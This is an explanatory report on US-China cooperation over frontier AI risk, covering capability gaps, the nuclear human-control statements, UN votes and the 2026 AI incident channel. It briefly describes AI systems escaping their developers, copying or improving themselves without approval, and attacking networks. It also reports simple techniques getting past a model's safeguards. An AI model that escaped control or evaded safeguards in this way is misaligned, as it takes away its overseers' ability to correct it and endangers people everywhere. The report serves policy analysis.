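# International cooperation on frontier AI risk between leading and following states

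## Leading states, following states and the risks they share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States or China, but the models could cause harm anywhere. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI safety summit, governments described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) opens with this quotation.

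The United States is the leading state, meaning that its developers have the most capable models. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Every other country is a following state, but the term covers two very different positions. China is a close rival whose developers release models that trail the American ones by months. Most countries have no domestic frontier developer to regulate, and their citizens and ministries use models that foreign companies host or publish.

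A few countries are hard to classify as leading or following. In France, Mistral AI trains its own large models, but its Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about twelve points lower on Epoch AI's capabilities index than OpenAI's o3, released in April. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it.

### How large the gap is

Analysts usually measure the gap by counting the months between the release of a follower's model and the release of leading models that performed about as well. Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is slightly different from comparing China with the United States. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Users can reach a closed model only through an interface that the developer controls.

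In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models since January 2026 by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months.

The gap between open and closed models is only a proxy for the gap between China and the United States, since some Chinese models are closed (Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus) and some American ones are open (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b). This probably made little difference in May. In Epoch AI's table, the open Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 and the closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, against 158.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The larger problem is that a developer may keep its strongest model to itself or share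 it with only a few selected users, and a comparison of public releases would miss it.

A score also doesn't measure the resources behind a model, such as compute, the processing power used to train or run it. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much. So a country's models may perform almost as well as the leader's even if it has far fewer resources for keeping up.

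The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked at cyber capabilities alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Each also attacked a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

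AISI's figure is closer to a comparison between states because both models are Chinese, but it is still a proxy. AISI warns against using it to draw conclusions about other capabilities, and says its test set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly. It also declines to predict whether open models will repeat the jump it saw in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber capability since AISI began testing.

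Direct comparisons of China and the United States give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months, though its data stop at December 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier.

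Later reports seem to contradict one another. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, had nearly erased the American lead, based on a ranking in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Five days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a test in which models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. The strongest models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code on the target, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

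In October, the Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind American ones. Less than two weeks later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best Chinese one scored 47. The article says the lag could grow to nine months if American firms succeed in curbing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to acquire some of its abilities. Several Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

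The small gaps come from single tests. Bloomberg's 3 per cent is the difference between 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark, which can't be converted into months. Estimates based on many tasks range from four months to about eight, and those that compare the two countries directly are at the upper end. About seven months is the most reasonable single figure. It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing, because AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed up to June, and Barry's October figure is based on a different set of tests.

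For a country with no frontier developer, the lag between closed and open models is roughly the time before a capability that an American company restricts becomes free to download, both for the country's own engineers and for anyone who wishes it harm. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. A government whose banks and hospitals lack that access can do less to prepare in that time.

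### Four kinds of risk

The risks differ in who can cause the harm and who suffers it, and a state's chances of protecting itself depend largely on both.

| Risk | Who can cause the harm | Who suffers it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by nonstate actors | A terrorist group, criminal group or individual with access to a capable model | Whomever they attack, in any country |
| Loss of control | A developer whose system acts against its intentions in ways it cannot readily stop | Potentially everyone, including countries that build no such systems |
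| Military escalation | Armed forces that rely on AI in a crisis | The states in the conflict and their neighbours |
| Pressure of the race | The leading state and its close rivals together | Everyone exposed to the other three risks |

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. A nonstate actor is anyone who does this without a government's authority. A state can partly protect itself against misuse by securing its own networks and requiring its own developers to watch for suspicious users and cut them off. Neither measure restricts the use of a model whose weights a foreign company has published. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from open weights and share copies, which the developer cannot recall.

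GLM-5.3 is the clearest example so far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an obvious interest in the result, but government testers had found similar weaknesses in earlier Chinese models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's staff asked again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks for UK AISI and CAISI. According to an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

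A seven-month lead therefore gives the United States little protection against this risk. A model that trails the frontier may still be good enough for a criminal to use, and American rules do not bind the company that releases it. Fasano and colleagues grant that the same capabilities help defenders, which is one reason following states may not want such releases to stop.

The risk of losing control of an AI system starts with its developer. The leading state can do more than anyone else by itself to reduce this risk, because the companies with the most capable systems are under its jurisdiction and it can regulate them without anyone's consent, but it cannot regulate a laboratory in a rival state. A country with no frontier developer has even fewer options. It bears the consequences of the precautions others choose, and has a say in them only if it can negotiate one.

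A leading state can help others without any agreement by sharing safety techniques. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from fewer accidents and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. They suggest that a state could share some AI safety techniques in the same way, such as a reliable way to stop a system from copying or improving itself without human approval.

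Military escalation is the growth of a conflict beyond what either side intended. AI could contribute by misreading a warning, or by speeding up events until commanders have no time to check its output. A state that keeps people in charge of its own weapons is still in danger if its adversary does not, so no state can deal with this risk alone. The gap in AI capability matters less for this risk than for others, because a nuclear power with second-rate models can do as much damage as one with the best. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Bucknall and colleagues count among the cases where reducing a risk takes collective action. They also mention making each side's behaviour easier to predict. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's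 territory, with sensors of an agreed standard.

The pressure of the race makes the other three risks worse. A government or company that fears being overtaken has reason to shorten its safety tests and deploy systems before it understands them. Each side might prefer that both slow down, but still hurry because it fears the other will not. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a September 2026 essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, or Chinese projects that do not slow down will pull ahead. On the estimate above, they could slow down by about seven months. Qian quotes and criticises the essay in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

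Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead how big it should be, they could give no clear answer. Some of their worries concern advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its industry uses almost two-thirds of that power, and electricity does not make up for missing advanced chips. If Qian is right, widening the gap will not by itself bring restraint. Still, officials who plan for the worst have some reason to distrust published scores, which leave out unreleased models.

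A state that slows down alone removes only its own share of the danger and may give its rival an advantage. States far behind are not in the race and cannot slow it down. The United States and China disagree about who is to blame for the race.

### Coordination and collaboration

Bucknall and colleagues use "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the parties acknowledge a shared view, for example in a communiqué, or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently and in parallel. In collaboration, they pursue a goal jointly, as when two teams work in the same laboratory. Other scholars define these terms differently.

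Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed their intention to guide AI towards beneficial uses. The statement set up no joint effort to act on that intention. The Kimi K3 evaluation was a collaboration, since British and American officials ran the tests together and published one result. It was an easy case because the two countries are allies and were examining a third country's product. Bucknall and colleagues found far less cooperation on AI between the American and Chinese governments than between the two countries' academics, who work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Coordination requires little trust, but a party can neglect its promise without anyone noticing. Collaboration produces more tangible results, but it also lets each partner see how the other works,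 which is itself a risk when the partners are rivals.

Three questions help in comparing arrangements. The first is whether the parties agreed on a shared opinion, a duty that each carries out at home, or joint work. The second is whom the arrangement burdens most. A ban on publishing the weights of strong cyber models would mainly restrict Chinese developers, whose best models are often open, whereas a cap on the largest training runs would restrict American developers first. The third is whether the parties can verify each other's compliance. This is fairly simple for a ban on publishing weights, because anyone could download weights published in breach of it. It is much harder for a limit on training, because a breach may take place inside a guarded data centre.

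## Agreements to keep humans in control of nuclear and military decisions

American and Chinese leaders have come closer to a shared rule on military escalation than on any other AI risk. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi extended the idea to major military actions, according to a member of the American cabinet. Neither commitment is a treaty or has any means of enforcement.

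### The 2024 nuclear statement

Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). According to the White House readout, the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and committed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They signed no joint document, but China's own readout also included the nuclear commitment.

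The two governments took about a year to agree on that sentence. Their leaders met in California in November 2023 and agreed to open government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. That month Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match a promise that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022. China did not do so until November, although its leaders had no obvious reason to refuse.

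The earlier American promise was also broader. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence does not mention informing the decision, which is most of the work AI might do. Satellites and radars pick up signs of a possible launch, analysts or software judge whether the signs are real, and staff or software draw up options. The leader then decides, and a communications network carries the order to the forces. A state could automate every step before the leader's decision and still comply with the Lima sentence.

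The steps before a decision can matter as much as the decision itself. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false, partly because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles. An officer who sees only an AI system's finished assessment, not the raw signals, may have less basis for such doubt. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a warning at the 2026 Nuclear Ban Forum that the time pressure on commanders could also reach national leaders.

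Two rivals might leave early warning out of such an agreement for two reasons. Software that filters out false alarms could make accidental war less likely, so banning it might do harm. A detailed rule would also require each side to discuss how its warning systems work, which both keep secret. But if early warning is left out, the agreement only requires that a person make the final decision, and doesn't address whether that person can still judge independently.

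### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. He used the term "super intelligence", or SI, which is the Trump administration's name for AI and does not imply a system beyond human ability.

Bessent's wording changed during the interview, which The Straits Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which, taken literally, would cover a single drone choosing a target. He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which would still allow it to be autonomous in smaller ones. Later he said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should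 be launched without a human being involved". Under that wording, a general could order an attack and leave every later decision to machines.

China's account does not mention military use. The Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it does not say that Trump agreed, and it could as easily refer to civilian systems that escape their developers' control. Rediff (2026) printed both versions but still presented the military understanding as something both men had agreed.

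The American broadcaster VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. The White House did publish a statement after a separate meeting between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin on the day of the talks. That statement, quoted in Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on nuclear risks. The public evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is therefore weaker than for the Lima statement, which both governments published.

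TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. The day after the meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI that might eventually settle these questions, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of those either. No later text was publicly known by early December. The next occasion for one was the G20 summit due in Miami that month. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington was treating the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

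### Why unequal rivals can agree on this

Most limits on weapons or AI constrain one side more than the other. China has a little over 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China therefore has little reason to accept a limit on its arsenal now, and Beijing has long insisted that the other two make substantial cuts first. An agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launches avoids this dispute because it applies the same requirement to each country, whatever the size of its arsenal.

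An agreement to keep a person in charge of launch orders also doesn't limit competition in AI, because it takes no chips, models or data centres away from either country. When CNBC asked Bessent how Washington could limit military AI with China and still try to win the AI race, he replied that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he called Chinese models dangerous and said that the United States had to stay ahead. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the leaders still discussed AI.

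Each side also gains from the other's restraint, since an accidental war would harm both. If China's warning system is less reliable, the United States has more reason to want a person checking that system's warnings. China has reason to fear that the United States will trust its own better systems enough to act on their warnings within minutes.

All this is much more convincing for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. The decision to launch a nuclear weapon is rare and belongs to the head of state, who gives up no power by refusing to delegate it. Conventional war involves thousands of quick decisions, and a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. The Pentagon has similar ambitions. Defence Secretary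 Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). If the Shenzhen understanding really covered every military decision, both countries would have to give up something they want, so they may have accepted it because of the word "major".

Even in the nuclear case, keeping humans in control does not burden all countries quite equally. A country with a small arsenal has more reason to fear that a surprise attack would destroy most of it, and so more reason to speed up its response. The Lima statement also allows this, since a country can automate its warning system and still leave the final order to a person.

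### Whether a promise nobody can check is worth having

The obvious objection is that neither side can tell whether the other is keeping its promise. Command posts are among a state's most secret places, and engineers can change their software without any outward sign. Even an inspector who got in and saw an officer at a console might not know whether that officer ever overrules the machine. On this view, the leaders at Lima and Shenzhen could look responsible without giving anything up. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, made a similar complaint about the three-way talks in Shenzhen. He told AP that the world needed "more than diplomatic theater and photo opportunities", though he allowed that the meeting could start a process leading to sustained negotiations.

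A state has little to gain from secretly breaking the Lima promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. A government might automate its nuclear response to convince an enemy that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation. But this deters an attack only if the enemy knows about the system, so a secret one would add risk without adding deterrence. The promise is therefore fairly credible without inspections, but it probably changes little of what states do, because they have little wish to break it. States have more reason to cheat on a similar promise about conventional weapons, because autonomy that they keep secret can give them a real advantage in battle.

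Defenders also argue that declarations change what people expect. An officer who opposes automating some part of the nuclear chain can point to a commitment by the head of state, and a foreign government can ask about a suspicious programme without seeming to make a new demand. The history of the sentence that Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed is mixed evidence for this, because it helped when both governments already wanted to negotiate but did not restrain a government that didn't. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Two years later their governments signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, with inspections on each other's territory. Russia joined the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council in repeating the sentence in January 2022, then invaded Ukraine the next month and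 issued nuclear threats.

A declaration might also give technical experts a subject to work on. Liao, who agrees with the principle reported from Shenzhen, thinks that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. He also says concrete scenarios are still lacking for how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. American and Chinese experts could work on such scenarios together without showing each other any real system, and could then say how much time and information a person needs to be in control.

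The governments published no definition of human control in the two years between Lima and Shenzhen. The closest thing to a follow-up was their agreement in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications, alongside the new incident channel, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. In Shenzhen, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism that would include Russia. Such lines could help after a false alarm, but they set no limit on how much of the warning a machine may produce.

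Domestic law could make the promise harder to abandon. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, which is meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the American military adopts AI. Frudd notes that Congress has not passed it.

### How other states voted and signed

While the two leaders made their own arrangements, most other governments asked for broader ones, which the United States increasingly opposed. The table lists the main United Nations votes. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on texts before the full Assembly does.

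| Text | For / against / abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, 2023 | 164 / 5 / 8 | Did not oppose or abstain | Abstained |
| Military AI, First Committee, 2024 | 165 / 2 / 6 | Did not oppose or abstain | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Military AI, General Assembly, December 2025 | 167 / 5 / 5 | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| AI in nuclear command, General Assembly, December 2025 | 118 / 9 / 44 | Against | Did not oppose |

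The United States changed its position on military AI within a year. In 2024 only North Korea and Russia opposed a UN resolution on the subject that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The 2025 version called informal meetings in Geneva, and the United States voted against it, as did Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The meetings, held on 15–17 June 2026, were the first under UN auspices on military AI and international security, according to Klare (2026), *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. In October the American delegation told the First Committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss the subject, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

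The nuclear resolution, which Mexico proposed, is the closest of these texts to the Lima statement. It demands human control and oversight over nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI, and not just over the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists nine opponents, including the United States, Britain and France, which had all promised human control in 2022.

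Nuclear powers' votes on the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) probably had more to do with disarmament than with AI. The resolution opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it asks for human control only until that happens. A nuclear power can accept human control and still object to tying it to disarmament. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, also lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among the resolution's limits, along with rivalry and uneven commitments.

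Outside the UN, governments have met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the outcome but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Neither the United States nor China signed. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

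The clearest limit on what the United States will agree to concerns autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump met Xi, a week-long conference under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons closed with a pledge to hold more talks on possible rules within two years. Around 100 countries had wanted to regulate weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The American position is hard to reconcile with the broadest reading of what Bessent said the day before the conference closed, but it is easily consistent with the narrowest, since a person can launch an operation in which the weapons choose their own targets.

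States without nuclear weapons have asked for a wider promise than the one made in Lima. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in early-warning, command and communications systems. AP reported that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the parties' conference. The parties would suffer from a nuclear war started by a false alarm, but they have no warheads to offer in exchange for a wider promise.

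## The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. A warning lets the government receiving it protect its networks, and may stop it from mistaking an accident for an attack. By early December neither government had published any rules for using the channel.

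### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American one, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. The Americans described their approach to AI safety and raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued separate accounts and no joint statement.

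Neither delegation could do much about the other's complaint. The Commerce Department, which sets American export controls on chips, did not lead the talks, and a Chinese diplomat could not realistically concede that his government misused AI. The delegations did not meet again, although Biden and Xi agreed on their nuclear statement in Lima six months later.

Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue so that AI would better serve human progress and the common good. According to World Journal, Bessent described a narrower purpose, which was to agree on best practices and keep the most advanced models away from nonstate actors.

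In July, Reuters reported that US and Chinese officials would hold the Trump administration's first AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) expected the main topics to be the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious of the invitation. They thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls on China anyway.

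The officials met in New York on the weekend before the visit, during trade negotiations. On 20 September the American side proposed an alert system in which each government would tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent argued that the two leading AI powers needed more transparency between them, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). The Chinese state news agency called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, in a report that China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi's visit ended five days later with an agreement on the dialogue and the channel.

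### One agreement in two texts

The White House published its summary late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes from the American summary, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives sentences from the Chinese summary in English.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
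|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

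The texts agree on nearly everything of substance. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel. The Chinese phrase "AI-related incidents" looks broader than "SI incidents", since it could include a fraud in which a criminal merely used a chatbot. The difference is probably an accident of translation, because the Chinese headline of Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026) uses only "AI incidents".

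Both texts also refer to the "next" meeting, which suggests that the two governments counted New York as the first. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, also called it their first AI dialogue, which is correct only if Geneva is excluded. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as the first.

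The two sides disagree slightly over the name. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), and Trump wrote on social media that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could keep discussing the question, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. China then kept "AI" in its own text. Read literally, "SI incidents" could mean only those involving a machine beyond human ability, which would exclude most of the incidents the channel is meant to cover. The Trump administration does not use the term in that sense, and an agreed list of examples would remove the doubt.

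More importantly, neither summary sets a deadline for a warning or requires the other side to answer one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The agreement was closer to the American approach than to the Chinese one, but China could accept it because it did not have to give up its own proposal. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) records an exchange on 28 September in which a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China had changed its position. The reporter said that China had long argued for broad multilateral rules, including ethical guidelines, while the United States preferred a limited arrangement for safety and early warning. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing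 AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States.

### The agenda and what it leaves out

Most of what is publicly known about the agenda comes from Bessent. According to Yeni Şafak, he said after the September summit that the talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to nonstate actors and responses to AI agents that nobody can control. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software and websites on its own.

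In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and warned against illusions about their differences.

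These subjects are easier for rivals to discuss than most because neither government gains if an agent escapes its developer or a terrorist group learns to make a pathogen. Testing is harder to discuss, because a detailed test for dangerous abilities can also show a rival what the tester knows about them. Officials could still compare how long they test a model, or who decides whether it is safe to release, without exchanging the test questions.

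The main omission from both governments' 2026 summaries of the AI talks is chip controls, although China had complained in Geneva about American restrictions. After the Commerce Department's latest restrictions in November, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The September texts on AI also omit intellectual property, which Asia Times had expected to be near the top of the agenda.

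Trump also ruled out sharing technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above the roughly seven months that the published comparisons support, and said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Leaving out chips allowed the two governments to reach an agreement, but the dispute over chips could still disrupt it. American officials negotiated the channel alongside tariffs, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A government that wants to retaliate without harming its own trade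 could easily suspend a dialogue on AI.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the US–China relationship could bear for now, VOA reported. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so each side has a reason to hold back. McGuire still thought talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

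### The November round

There is no public record that officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November. By early December neither government had announced a date, a list of participants or any results. On 17 November, two days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming.

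The leaders' meeting may have replaced the round. The Korea Times suggested in September that the White House meant the Shenzhen meeting when it promised an exchange by November, and Bessent said in his speech that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But the meeting lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the leaders also discussed trade, Taiwan, Iran and oil shipments, so they are very unlikely to have settled who answers an alert at night.

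On 19 November China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade, a new US–China body that handles tariff cuts, had met by video on 13 November. If AI officials had also met that month, one of the two governments would probably have mentioned it. The lack of any announcement is weak evidence, since governments often keep security talks quiet, but it suggests the AI talks were more likely delayed, or replaced by the leaders' meeting, than held in secret.

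The only thing to come out of Shenzhen on civilian AI was the word "guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails". Neither phrase appears in China's account as Global Times reported it, or in what Bessent told CNBC about the reported understanding on military AI.

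In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been using the word for things already agreed, such as the channel. Without a text it is impossible to tell which, so the guardrails are best treated as a stated intention.

### What a working channel needs

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and starts breaking into Chinese computers. Before a useful warning can reach Beijing, the laboratory has to notice the incident and report it to Washington. Officials there must decide that it is serious enough to pass on, find the right person in Beijing, and describe the incident without giving away secrets. Someone in Beijing then has to answer. If any of these steps fails, the channel is useless.

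**Domestic reporting.** Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, but the report goes to the state's emergency services office, which does not handle relations with China. A federal reporting requirement would let a warning reach China in fewer steps.

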